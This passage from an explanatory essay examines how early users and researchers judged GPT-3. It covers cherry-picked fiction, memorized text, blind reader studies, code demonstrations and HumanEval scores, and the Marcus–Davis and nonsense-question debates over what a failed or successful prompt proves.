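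Sabeti said he was mainly trying to steer the story towards a particular ending before it outgrew the context window, so many of the suggestions he discarded may have been good. This means much of the plot came from him, even though he wrote none of the text after the opening. He found GPT-3 better at inventing the next event than at keeping to an overall plot.

Sabeti's figures can't be compared directly with Branwen's, because Branwen chose among whole poems while Sabeti chose at every step, and each choice affected all the later ones. A page made Sabeti's way can look as good as one made Branwen's way, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model does by itself. Choosing at every step can hide the main weakness of GPT-3's fiction, its loss of coherence over longer passages. Sabeti himself thought the fiction was coherent for "only a paragraph or two" without a person picking the best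 version.

He also claimed that GPT-3 could already write better fiction than most people, in any style. He offered no comparison with human stories, and a story that needed a person to make a choice every few lines doesn't support the claim.

CJW, a writer who joined the beta hoping for something like William Burroughs's experiments with cut-up text, found GPT-3 technically impressive but "kinda boring". CJW thought its narrative prose was functional but never surprising, and that it did better on very short pieces, such as analogies and "two-sentence" horror stories. The three horror stories it wrote for CJW are all longer than two sentences. CJW also found that the API flagged ordinary words and even vague mentions of death, which made it harder to use for horror.

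CJW left out most of the dull narrative experiments, and Branwen and Sabeti left out completions they didn't like, so readers mainly saw what each writer found worth discussing.

### Text that GPT-3 had memorized

Some of GPT-3's best lines came from existing works. When the parody prompt named George Orwell, GPT-3 produced the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* with no mention of Harry Potter. When the prompt named Edgar Allan Poe, the output began with the opening of "The Raven" and then got stuck repeating the phrase "only this and nothing more". When CJW had GPT-3 speak as Burroughs, its first sentence was a real quotation and the rest was invented. One long answer in the Marcus Aurelius interview is very close to a passage in his *Meditations*.

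Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" was the extreme case of GPT-3 repeating an existing poem instead of writing a new one. Branwen could not get a new version with any settings, and GPT-3 returned to Carroll's text even after Branwen added lines in which the hero's sword bounced off the monster. Another user eventually got a different poem by interrupting the verses with shouts from a dance song.

Memorization is a particular problem for imitations of famous authors. Putting an author's name in the prompt helps GPT-3 imitate the style, but also makes it more likely to reproduce the author's actual sentences. Readers may credit the model with copied lines when they are less familiar with the author. Branwen recommended searching for completions online and thought many had no close match, but did not report how many of the published samples had passed this check.

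Branwen did sort one set of completions in this way. He had GPT-3 complete each of 20 corny jokes supplied by the researcher Douglas Summers-Stay, with the others in the prompt. GPT-3 gave the familiar punchline, or one very close to it, for 12 of them. Branwen thought two of the other eight were fairly legitimate jokes. One was that a joke becomes a "dad joke" when it isn't funny. Neither depended on how a word sounds, which fits with GPT-3's failure to rhyme. So GPT-3 was mostly reproducing memorized jokes, and a post showing only the funniest answers would have given a very different impression.

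### What blind readers preferred

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the kind of test that users in 2020 had not run. Writers from leading American creative writing programmes competed with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write up to 450 words in the style of a prize-winning author. The experiment covered 50 authors. The models first worked from a prompt with instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

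Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt at a time, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. The 28 expert readers were trained writers, who never judged their own work, and the 516 general readers were college graduates. Chakrabarty and colleagues reported most results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the underlying choices. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, then in this design

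odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The odds ratio of 0.13 for expert judgements of prompted writing therefore means that experts preferred the AI excerpt about 27% of the time. The table gives all the results in this form.

| AI writing | Readers | Chose AI for style | Chose AI for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Expert | 29% | 27% |
| Prompted | General | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Expert | 74% | 58% |
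| Fine-tuned | General | 80% | 70% |

In the prompted condition, which is the closest to what Branwen and Sabeti did, general readers slightly preferred the quality of the AI writing, while experts clearly preferred the human writing. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found the same split across earlier studies. Ordinary readers favoured AI texts in two of them, in one case over canonical authors such as Shakespeare, and literary experts favoured professional writers in two others.

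General readers also hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted writing. They scored 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. One blogger's opinion of a GPT-3 story is therefore a poor guide to what another reader would think.

Fine-tuning made a large difference, especially to the experts. CJW had wanted to load an author's complete works into GPT-3 and have it write in the author's style, and this experiment suggests that the idea was good. In 2020, Branwen had doubted that fine-tuning GPT-3 on literature would help nearly as much as it had helped GPT-2. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed many of the signs that the AI excerpts were machine-written, such as clichés, and cut a leading detection program's success rate from 97% to 3%.

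*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also reports that experts and general readers both preferred the AI writing after fine-tuning. The two groups' judgements of quality differed by 38.7 percentage points with prompting alone and by 6.7 after fine-tuning. The paper may be a further analysis of the same experiment, since its 150 comparisons with prompted models and 90 with fine-tuned ones match three pairs per author for 50 and 30 authors. It is therefore best not to count it as independent confirmation.

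These results don't show how good GPT-3's fiction was. The three models in the 2025 experiment were much more capable than davinci, but they had also been further trained to follow instructions. The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, described ChatGPT's voice as "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". This hardly fits Branwen's samples from davinci, which were often obscene and sometimes incoherent. Expert readers might have disliked davinci's prose for different reasons, or preferred it.

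## Code and other tasks that users framed themselves

The GPT-3 paper does not test the model's ability to write programs. From July 2020, API users posted videos and screenshots in which GPT-3 turned plain English into web pages, database queries and computer commands. Most posts showed successful runs, and their makers rarely counted the failures, although code should be easier to judge than fiction because anyone can run it.

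### Programs from plain descriptions

Sharif Shameem, co-founder of the start-up Debuild, posted the best-known examples. His first was a generator that turned a description of a web page into JSX, a mixture of JavaScript and web markup used with React, a toolkit for building interactive pages. Business Insider reported that his description of one page began "the google logo, a search box, and 2 lightgrey buttons".

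On 17 July Shameem announced a working React app he had made by describing it to GPT-3. A web developer shared the tweet in *If any of you are on Twitter and following the tech trends* and found it both amazing and alarming. Shameem's apps were small. One had buttons that raised or lowered a balance, and another was a very simple to-do list. The code often worked, sometimes after fairly minor fixes.

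Harland Duman got GPT-3 to write CSS, the code that sets a web page's colours and spacing, without giving it any examples. Duman also had it produce commands for git, a program that tracks changes to code, and found that it could also do the reverse.

Other users had GPT-3 write regular expressions, SQL and LaTeX. Here is an invented example of each:

| Notation | Purpose | Request | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
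| Regular expression | Finding text that fits a pattern | A five-digit postcode | `\b\d{5}\b` |
| SQL | Getting information from a database | Names of customers in Paris | `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE city = 'Paris';` |
| LaTeX | Typesetting formulas | The square root of x plus one | `\sqrt{x + 1}` |

Any of these could be wrong in ways a screenshot doesn't show. The regular expression also matches a five-digit price. The query fails if the database column is named "town", and GPT-3 doesn't have the column name unless the prompt includes it. The person asking for the formula may have wanted to add one after taking the square root.

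### Inside Jordan Singer's design plugin

Jordan Singer, a product designer at the payments company Square, built Designer, a plugin for Figma, a program for laying out app screens. A user typed a description of an app, and the plugin drew a screen. Singer posted a demonstration on Twitter on 18 July. The next day, he explained how it worked in his newsletter, I build my ideas (2020), in more detail than most people gave for their demonstrations.

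Much of the software behind Designer was older than GPT-3. In 2018, Singer had made a plugin called Assistant, which carried out single instructions such as "draw a red circle 500px". A language service called Wit turned the instruction into JSON that listed the shape, size, position and colour, and Singer's own code drew the result. For Designer, he reused some of that code and replaced Wit with GPT-3.

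The prompt held two examples, each a description of an app followed by JSON for its contents. One description in the newsletter is of a photo-sharing app. The JSON for the bar at the top of its screen reads:

```
"navigation": [
{"icon": "camera"},
{"title: "Photos"},
{"icon": "message"}
],
```

The text is missing a quotation mark after "title", so a standard JSON parser would reject all of it. If the error was in one of Singer's examples, GPT-3 could easily have copied it into later output.

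From a new description to a finished screen, the process ran as follows.

1. GPT-3 received the examples and the new description, and continued the text with JSON in the same layout.
2. Singer's code read the JSON and drew the outline of a phone.
3. Wherever the JSON called for a photo, the code fetched a sample picture from Unsplash, a library of free photographs. It got the icons from a public collection called Feather.
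4. The code arranged everything on the screen, relying on several assumptions about what a photo app looks like.

By Singer's account, GPT-3 wrote only a list of what should appear on the screen, so it did not write the instructions that drew it. The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020) instead described the prompt as containing Figma code, which GPT-3 then learned to write. Singer said on Twitter that the plugin was doing more with the output "than I'd like to admit" (jsngr, 2020). GPT-3's part was still an advance on Assistant, which could take only one instruction at a time.

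Singer was most impressed that, after two examples, GPT-3 generated a new app description and the JSON for it. This is normal for a base model, since a document with two such pairs is likely to contain a third. He called the process training, although it changed only the prompt.

According to the Times, the output was sometimes flawed but usually worked after "a tweak or two". Singer warned his readers that not every example would work. He did not report how many descriptions he had tried.

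Two examples were typical of these demonstrations, though OpenAI's few-shot tests used 10 to 100. One API user, in *GPT-3 Project ideas with code*, recommended one to three and suspected that more could make the model less flexible. Code examples are also long, so the context window would not have held many more.

### Why a model of web text could write code

OpenAI had not set out to teach GPT-3 to program, but ordinary web pages contain a lot of code. Tutorials, manuals and question-and-answer sites often describe what a piece of code does and then show it, so learning to predict these pages trains a model to produce code from a description. A request for a web page therefore works rather like the colon prompt for translation, provided the prompt's layout makes code the most likely text to come next.

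The order in which code and its description usually appear affects how well a model can produce one from the other. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) described Codex, a version of GPT that OpenAI had trained further on code. They worked mainly with docstrings, the short descriptions that Python programmers put at the top of a function. Codex could write code from a docstring because code normally follows one. Producing a docstring from code was hard enough that they trained a separate model for it. Duman may have succeeded in both directions with git because people who write about git sometimes put the explanation before the command and sometimes after it.

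Singer invented his format, so it was very unlikely to have been in GPT-3's training data. But that data probably included plenty of JSON, and most of his labels repeated words from the description. For example, a camera icon became `"icon": "camera"`. The two examples only had to show which words to keep and where to put them.

GPT-3's tokenizer was a handicap here, as it was for arithmetic, because it used many tokens on the runs of spaces that indent code. For Codex, Chen and colleagues added tokens that each stood for a run of spaces, so code took about 30% fewer tokens. When OpenAI announced Codex in August 2021, it put GPT-3's limit at 4 kilobytes of Python, compared with 14 for Codex. Four kilobytes, which had to include the prompt, is about 100 lines of 40 characters.

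### What OpenAI had already shown

In May 2020, before the API opened to users, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman demonstrated a model writing code from English instructions at Build, Microsoft's developer conference. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft demos supercomputer built with OpenAI* (2020) noted that the situations were prepared in advance. A columnist for VentureBeat (2020) thought the demonstration was incredible but "not terribly practical".

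WIRED later reported that the model shown at Build had been fine-tuned on code from GitHub, where programmers store and share their work, so its output was not evidence of what GPT-3 could do with a prompt alone.

OpenAI's examples at the API launch on 11 June were closer to what users did. VentureBeat reported that day that they included completing code from function names and comments, making spreadsheet tables with suggested categories, and translating English into Unix commands from a handful of samples. VentureBeat did not specify which model produced each example, so the code completion may have come from a fine-tuned one. Generating Unix commands is the same kind of task as Duman's git commands from a month earlier. OpenAI said in the announcement that success would vary with the complexity of the task.

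OpenAI already knew before the launch that GPT-3 could write code, although the published benchmarks did not cover this ability. The Times wrote in November 2020 that the code had surprised even GPT-3's designers. That may well be true, but they must have been surprised before the launch. Users did find particular uses that OpenAI had not shown, such as Singer's plugin.

### GPT-3's score on HumanEval

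In July 2021, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced HumanEval, a test of code writing with 164 short programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because the solutions to many existing ones were already on GitHub. Each prompt gives the function's name, its inputs and a docstring, often with a few sample inputs and outputs. The model has to write the rest of the function. A program then runs the result on an average of 7.7 tests, and the answer counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

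The problems vary a lot in difficulty. Codex passed about 90% of the time on a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, 17% of the time on one that adds up the odd numbers in even positions, and once in 200 attempts on one that undoes a simple scrambling of a text.

Chen and colleagues reported the chance of solving a problem within k attempts, which they called pass@k. They generated n = 200 programs for each problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

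pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k programs out of n. They then averaged this over all the problems.

| Model | Parameters | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, no extra training on code | 12 billion | 0% | not given |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |
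| Codex-S | 12 billion | 37.7% | 77.5% |

Codex-S was trained further on correct standalone functions. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models by other developers, were trained on text that was 8% GitHub code. GPT-J did far better than a GPT model twice its size, so on this test the amount of code in the training text mattered more than the number of parameters.

The paper's abstract states that GPT-3 solved 0% of the problems, but the model in the paper's graph had 12 billion parameters. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) also gives that size. People often quote the 0% as davinci's score, but davinci was more than 14 times as large, and Chen and colleagues did not report its score separately. It might have solved a few problems.

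Some outside evidence suggests that GPT-3 would not have solved many. In May 2021, WIRED reported that GPT-Neo did better than GPT-3 on a benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and other researchers, and that the best model succeeded 14% of the time on the introductory problems. Chen and colleagues report only 3.9% for GPT-Neo's first attempt at those problems. The higher figure is probably the share of individual tests passed, while the lower one includes only programs that passed every test.

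### How the demonstrations and the score fit together

A model that fails nearly every HumanEval problem can still produce a striking demonstration without anyone cheating, partly because the tasks are different. Shameem's Google-like page is a list of things to display, and each phrase in the description corresponds to a line or two of code. Many HumanEval problems instead require the model to work out a procedure.

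Chen and colleagues measured how Codex's success rate fell as procedures got longer. They built docstrings by chaining simple operations, such as converting a text to lower case and removing every third character. Each extra operation divided the success rate by two or three. At that rate, a model that completed one operation 80% of the time would complete five between 1% and 5% of the time. GPT-3, which had no special training on code, probably did no better.

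The standard of success differed as well. In one HumanEval problem, the program must add the odd numbers in even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the correct answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, which puts 5 and 7 in even positions. A program that counted from one would look almost identical but return 1 and score nothing, whereas a web page with a button slightly out of place still looks like a success. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* describes experiments in which even the smallest models wrote Python with correct syntax about 80% of the time, so code in a screenshot can easily look right and still be wrong.

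People also chose what to post. If one of 200 generated programs is correct, a program picked at random from them has a 0.5% chance of being correct (pass@1), and a random set of 100 has a 50% chance of including the correct one (pass@100). A user who keeps retrying therefore has a good chance of getting something worth posting from a model that nearly always fails. But retrying can't fully explain the successes people posted, because Chen and colleagues found that GPT models of about GPT-Neo's size stayed near 0% on HumanEval even with 100 attempts.

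The difference was probably due in part to the prompts. Singer showed GPT-3 two complete solutions, while a HumanEval prompt contains none. Users could also reword a description after a failure, or correct the output by hand. At the time, nobody seems to have tested davinci on HumanEval with solved examples in the prompt, so it is hard to say how much the examples would have helped.

Mistakes in a prompt could have made the output worse. Chen and colleagues found that Codex wrote worse code when the code in its prompt contained subtle bugs, even when the prompt told it to write correct code. The effect was stronger in larger models. Branwen observed a similar effect in prose, where GPT-3 continued careless writing with more careless writing.

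### Whether users' demonstrations led to Codex

OpenAI was working on code generation before the API opened, so Shameem and Singer can't have prompted it to build Codex by showing that GPT-3 could program. In May 2020, Chen and colleagues collected their training data from 54 million public GitHub repositories, and OpenAI showed its fine-tuned model at Build.

OpenAI's own people also gave a different account. Chen and colleagues wrote that their "early investigation of GPT-3" had shown that it could write simple programs from docstrings, which excited them because nobody had explicitly trained it to write code. Wojciech Zaremba, who managed the Codex team, gave the same account in an August 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Wojciech Zaremba*. He recalled that GPT-3 could write a function to add two numbers, and that OpenAI then decided to go "full steam ahead". He did not mention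 users at that point. The New York Times' *A.I. Can Now Write Its Own Computer Code* also traced Codex to the researchers' surprise at what GPT-3 could do.

A company may prefer to credit its own staff, but the date of the data collection is harder to dismiss. The demonstrations may still have affected later decisions, such as how much effort OpenAI put into Codex or which products it built. Earlier in the same interview, Zaremba said that letting other people probe a model was one of the best ways to see what it could do, but he was speaking generally, and there is no direct evidence that these demonstrations influenced OpenAI.

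Chen and colleagues cited one informal test by an outsider. In 2021, Woolf found GPT-Neo and GPT-J better at programming than existing GPT models, and Chen and colleagues confirmed this on HumanEval. But Woolf's finding was about rival models, and it came long after work on code had begun.

GPT-3's original training may not have improved the finished Codex much either. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from a trained GPT model gave no better results than starting from scratch, though training went faster. They thought this might be because they had so much code to train on.

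### Simplified texts, emoji and PDFs

Users also gave GPT-3 tasks outside programming that OpenAI had not tested in its paper. One popular prompt for simplifying a difficult text began "My second grader asked me what this passage means:", followed by the passage. A plain instruction to summarize doesn't specify the reader's age or patience, while mentioning a second grader makes short words and everyday comparisons likely. Andrew Mayne, an early user, made summaries for schoolchildren, and the idea also became an online service. OpenAI had again done this earlier, since VentureBeat's list of the launch examples includes simplified summaries.

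Mayne also had GPT-3 summarize films in emoji. *The Hunger Games* became a bow and arrow, a boxing glove, an ear of corn and a trophy. Most people who know the film can see how three of these relate to it, but they have already read the title. A more informative test would be to show people only the emoji and count how many could name the film.

Paras Chopra wrote a question-and-answer prompt that led GPT-3 to give a web address as its source after each answer. Asked when Richard Dawkins published *The Selfish Gene*, it gave 1976 and the address of the book's Wikipedia page. GPT-3 had no access to the web and predicted the address in the same way as any other text. Wikipedia addresses are easy to predict because they usually contain the article's title. For sites with less regular addresses, a user would have to open every link to find out whether the page existed and supported the answer.

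Users also had GPT-3 clean up text copied from PDFs. Such text often has line breaks in the middle of sentences, words split by hyphens, and page numbers in odd places. Simple software can remove the line breaks but may not be able to tell whether a hyphen belongs in a word, which GPT-3 could often judge from the sentence. The context window had to hold both the original and the cleaned version, which are about the same length, so the text in each request had to fit in less than half of the window. GPT-3 could also change a word or a number without any sign of the change. A user could catch most of these changes by having a program compare the two versions word by word, a check that would not work for a summary.

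## What a failed prompt proves and what a successful one proves

Several of GPT-3's low scores, including the one on Word in Context, turned out to depend on the prompt. Users took these cases as a reason to distrust reports of failure in general. Critics replied that a model that works only with the right wording has failed in a way that matters.

### Why users discounted failures

Gwern Branwen stated the users' view as a rule that sampling from a model can show that the model has some knowledge, but not that it lacks it. One working prompt is enough to establish that GPT-3 can do a task, because the claim means that at least one prompt gets the model to do it. To show that GPT-3 can't do the task, a tester would have to rule out every prompt. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a context window of 2,048 tokens, so the number of full-length prompts has more than 9,600 digits.

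Branwen compared a failed prompt to an IQ test taken by a child who dislikes the examiner. Anyone can deliberately score low on such a test, but high scores are rarely accidental. In *GPT-3*, his July 2020 post on fiction prompts, Sabeti likewise wrote that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work.

Branwen therefore wanted critics, before they published a failure, to check that the settings suited the task, find where the completion went wrong, work out what kind of text the model seemed to be continuing, and try several approaches. In his experience, most failures came from a context window that was too short, a poor prompt, tokens that hid letters or digits, or an unlucky random sample. He considered broader conclusions about language models only after ruling these out.

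In one AI Dungeon game, a player questioned a character based on Stephen Hawking, and the character said that three plates with one cookie on each held eight cookies. GPT-3 also wrote the player's next line, which politely disagreed and gave the right answer. Someone who read only the first reply would have recorded that GPT-3 failed to count to three.

### Marcus and Davis's 157 tests

The best-known published failures came from Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and founder of Robust.AI, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university. Their paper, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, lists 157 tests from August 2020. Most prompts were the start of a short story about everyday life, which GPT-3 had to continue sensibly. OpenAI had refused to give them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests for them. He ran most prompts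 twice, once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7, with a penalty on repetition and the least likely tokens excluded.

Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be hard, tried them on AI Dungeon first, and dropped any that the game continued sensibly, without recording how many they dropped. The 45% success rate on the remaining prompts can't be used to estimate how often GPT-3 failed on ordinary questions.

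In Marcus and Davis's most famous example, someone with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis thought it wrote this because phrases like it often follow such sentences. The story reads like the beginning of a poisoning, since a writer seldom mentions that a character can't smell a drink unless something is wrong with it. In a near-identical run, GPT-3 added a moral about knowing what you drink. The resemblance to a poisoning story makes the mistake easier to understand, but a writer who knew that grape juice is harmless would have ended the story differently.

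The settings made a large difference. The table shows the number of each verdict for the first 21 distinct prompts in the list that Summers-Stay ran both ways. The last row is for the same prompts in 2022, when Marcus and Davis repeated the exercise with text-davinci-002, a later model.

| Model and temperature | Success | Flawed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 in 2020, temperature 0 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
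| GPT-3 in 2020, temperature 0.7 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| text-davinci-002 in 2022, temperature 0.7 | 8 | 4 | 9 |

The 2020 model did far better on these prompts at temperature 0, as Branwen's warning about random sampling would suggest. When the two runs disagreed, Marcus and Davis chose the failing version for their magazine article. In one story, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. At temperature 0 the butt gets stuck in the glass, which they counted as a success, but the article printed the other completion, which changes the subject to the Cremation Association of North America. In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. The article printed the completion in which the host saws the door in half and left out the one in which the host takes the table apart. But they published the full list alongside the article, so readers could check.

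### Unreliability as a finding

In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, the MIT Technology Review article that presented these examples, Marcus and Davis anticipated the reply that a better prompt would have worked. They supplied one for the juice problem, in which they explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, told the story again, and offered two answers, "a dangerous mixture" and "a safe mixture". GPT-3 chose "a safe mixture".

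Marcus and Davis objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will give the right answer. Someone who already knows that grape juice is harmless can keep rewording the question until GPT-3 agrees, but someone trying to find out whether a drink is safe can't tell which answer is right and may stop at a wrong one. They concluded that GPT-3's performance was unreliable, and that this was a serious fault whatever it could do with ideal prompts.

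They also drew a stronger conclusion, that GPT-3 had learned only how words go together and never inferred anything about the world. Inconsistent answers don't establish this. People also forget a fact in one setting and recall it in another, and nobody concludes that they never knew it. The conclusion follows only if real knowledge would show up under any reasonable wording, which Branwen denied.

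The remaining disagreement is partly about what "can" means. Branwen wanted to know whether any prompt would work, while Marcus and Davis wanted to know whether an ordinary prompt would work reliably. If three in ten sensible wordings produce a right answer, GPT-3 has the ability in Branwen's sense but is too unreliable to use for advice about drinks.

Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander took up the argument in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. He understood Marcus to be saying that ridiculous mistakes prove a language model lacks the ability to model the world. Alexander replied that each version of GPT solved more reasoning problems than the last, and that Marcus couldn't name a kind that no future version would solve. *My Bet* describes a cycle in which critics publish failures, a bigger model gets the same items right, and the critics find harder ones. This record counts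 against predictions that language models will never do something, but it doesn't show that the original GPT-3 had the missing abilities, because a bigger model may have learned something new.

### Retesting published failures

Alexander also gave the GPT-3 of 2022 six of the failed prompts from the magazine article. It got four right and one wrong, and gave one questionable answer. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) objected that a test using only old failures can detect improvement but not decline.

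Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose a model never changes and has a 50% chance of being right on each attempt. Someone who retries six of its failures should expect three successes, and will get four or more about a third of the time.

Davis and Marcus reran the whole set, 80 prompts after they removed duplicates, and got 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. They described the rise in the success rate from 45% to 50% as slight. With samples this small, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points either way, so the results are compatible with a fair-sized improvement or none. Some answers got worse. When the prompt described six frogs on a log, then two leaving and three more arriving, GPT-3 correctly continued with "seven" in 2020, but the 2022 model wrote "5".

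The comparison also mixes temperatures, since the 2020 total includes runs at 0 while the 2022 tests all used 0.7. On the 21 prompts in the table, the newer model beat the older one by eight successes to two when both ran at 0.7, but it did worse than the older model at 0. The sample is small and other settings differed too, but the overall rise of five points probably understates the improvement at a given temperature.

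Another drawback of using published failures as test items is that the developer can read them. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3* (2022) raises the suspicion that OpenAI corrected the answers to questions that GPT-3 had got wrong in January and was getting right by March. It points to OpenAI's statement that about 40 contractors labelled data for training InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of the model. That isn't evidence that anyone corrected particular answers, since general training on instructions could have had the same effect. Testing the model on new questions of the same kind would help to separate the two explanations.

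### Questions about the eyes of the sun

A dispute over nonsense questions led to more careful measurements. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker, a software engineer with beta access, used OpenAI's default question-and-answer prompt, which contained five ordinary factual questions, each with a full-sentence answer. GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight, but it also answered that the sun has one eye and Lacker's foot has two. Asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it answered two.

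Lacker observed that GPT-3 had trouble responding that a question was nonsense or that it couldn't answer. When he asked who was president of the United States in 1600, it named Queen Elizabeth I. He was more careful than many who repeated his examples, and wrote that the default prompt included no nonsense questions and that other prompts did better. Every question in the text GPT-3 was continuing had a confident answer, so the natural continuation was another one.

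Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, answered with a prompt describing a conversation with a "brilliant AI" that replies "yo be real" to nonsense. He added two examples of nonsense questions, and GPT-3 began to reject Lacker's. Branwen called prompts of this kind uncertainty prompts.

Cammarata said he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so Sabeti ran a larger test for *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. He used 13 solved examples, five of them nonsense, and set the temperature to 0. He counted an answer as correct if GPT-3 correctly treated the question as sensible or nonsense, even if it got the facts wrong.

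| Type of question | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Common factual questions | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated questions | 8 of 10 |
| Sensible questions about impossible feats | 6 of 6 |
| Sensible questions with unknowable answers | 5 of 10 |
| Nonsense | 14 of 15 |

GPT-3 was right about 43 of the 51 questions, or 84%. Treating every question as sensible would have scored 71%. Its one mistake on a nonsense question was to give a formula for the volume of a square. It also answered "yes" when asked whether a person could walk to Mars, which counted as correct because the question made sense.

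The score of 10 out of 10 for common questions includes one that GPT-3 answered only after Sabeti changed the prompt. GPT-3 first rejected this question, which was about how a computer's hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that both of his examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and got a proper answer. He then turned the nonsense examples into eight similar but sensible questions, which he left out of the tally. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including three about rainbows in Hawaii and one about where people learn to play the piano. So the prompt did get GPT-3 to separate most sense from nonsense, but partly by how closely a question resembled the examples.

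The argument started again in 2022. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, LessWrong user rictic argued for a similar prompt without examples. One commenter who tried it on text-davinci-002 concluded that the model treated anything it didn't know as nonsense. Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was distinguishing ordinary questions from unusual ones, and added "I don't know" as a third possible reply. GPT-3 still dismissed a question about whether any Dutch landscape painting was within a mile of a hot dog stand as nonsense, and it replied "I don't know" when asked whether someone could put a tomato on top of a driver's licence.

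Davis thought GPT-3 was probably doing better than chance but was "certainly not reliable". Sabeti's results support this, since half of his unknowable questions came out as nonsense. Lacker's original examples therefore didn't show that GPT-3 couldn't recognize nonsense, and Cammarata's prompt didn't show that it could do so reliably.

### When a failure is evidence

If Branwen's rule applied without limit, no one could show that a model lacks an ability, because a defender could answer every failure by saying that someone might still find the right prompt. One could use the same argument to defend the claim that a model from 2019, or a program that picks words at random, can prove theorems.

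Failures can still make an ability less likely. Let a be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let s be the chance that the prompt works if it does. If a model without the ability always fails, then after one failure

P(ability | failure) = a(1 − s) / (a(1 − s) + 1 − a)

Suppose a, the probability that the model has the ability, is 50%. If a hasty prompt has a 30% chance of eliciting an ability the model has (s = 30%), its failure lowers a only to 41%. If ten independent prompts like this all failed, a would fall below 3%. Branwen's advice to critics amounts to asking them to use prompts with a higher s.

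But prompts are rarely independent. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022), Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues tried 20 templates for Word in Context on eight models, including davinci. The accuracies they plotted stay close to 50%. Without Brockman's earlier result of 69.3% with davinci, this would look like strong evidence that the model couldn't do the task. They scored all 20 templates on the first token of the model's answer, so the model could never write definitions first. The many failed attempts at rhyme may also have shared a flaw like this.

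Branwen's own parity test is a better example of an informative failure. The task is to say whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones, so 1101 gives "1" and 11 gives "0". In an answer to *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task*, he reported that GPT-3 couldn't do it, even when he put spaces between the digits to rule out a tokenizer problem. GPT-3 mostly copied the previous line, and the probability of each answer stayed near 50% no matter how many solved examples he added to the prompt.

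The token probabilities are more convincing evidence than a list of wrong answers. A model that can partly do a task usually gives the right answer a somewhat higher probability, even when it doesn't write that answer, but Davinci didn't. Adding examples didn't change the probabilities either, so the failure is less likely to come from a misunderstanding of what Branwen wanted.

Parity is also hard because changing any one digit changes the answer, so a model that accounts for all but one of the digits still has only a 50% chance of being right. GPT-3 has to combine every digit in the single pass that produces its answer.

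The result is still about answering in one step, and Branwen suggested writing out the calculation. *Bibliography (168)*, a list of links that includes users' later attempts, quotes one who invented a notation for working through the digits in pairs and found that GPT-3 "almost gets it right". Another had to explain how to calculate parity as well as what it was. Almost right isn't good enough on a task like this. If each step goes wrong with probability e, the final answer after n steps is correct with probability

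½ × (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ)

since two mistakes cancel out. With a 5% error rate, a string of 12 digits would come out right only 64% of the time. The evidence supports saying that davinci couldn't compute parity in one step, and that it was error-prone when users guided it through several.

### Prompts that do part of the work

A success needs checking too, since the prompt may contain some of the answer. Marcus and Davis's original juice story left the ending open. Their reworded version raised the possibility of danger and reduced the choice to two options, so a random guess would have been right half the time. To test whether GPT-3 was using information about juice, a tester could replace the juice with bleach, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and see whether the answer changed. The article gives the result only for grape juice.

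Readers can also see more in a completion than is there. One user had GPT-3 continue a lesson in which a parent explains that all "blargs" are "schminky" but not all schminkies are blargs. GPT-3 wrote that a blarg is a hairy man with a big nose who likes pink underwear, and that a schminky is an ugly person with no sense of fashion. The user said GPT-3 understood the logic perfectly, although these definitions don't make every blarg a schminky. Several more attempts produced nonsense, but the user still concluded that GPT-3 was capable of sophisticated logic and was acting like a dumb human.

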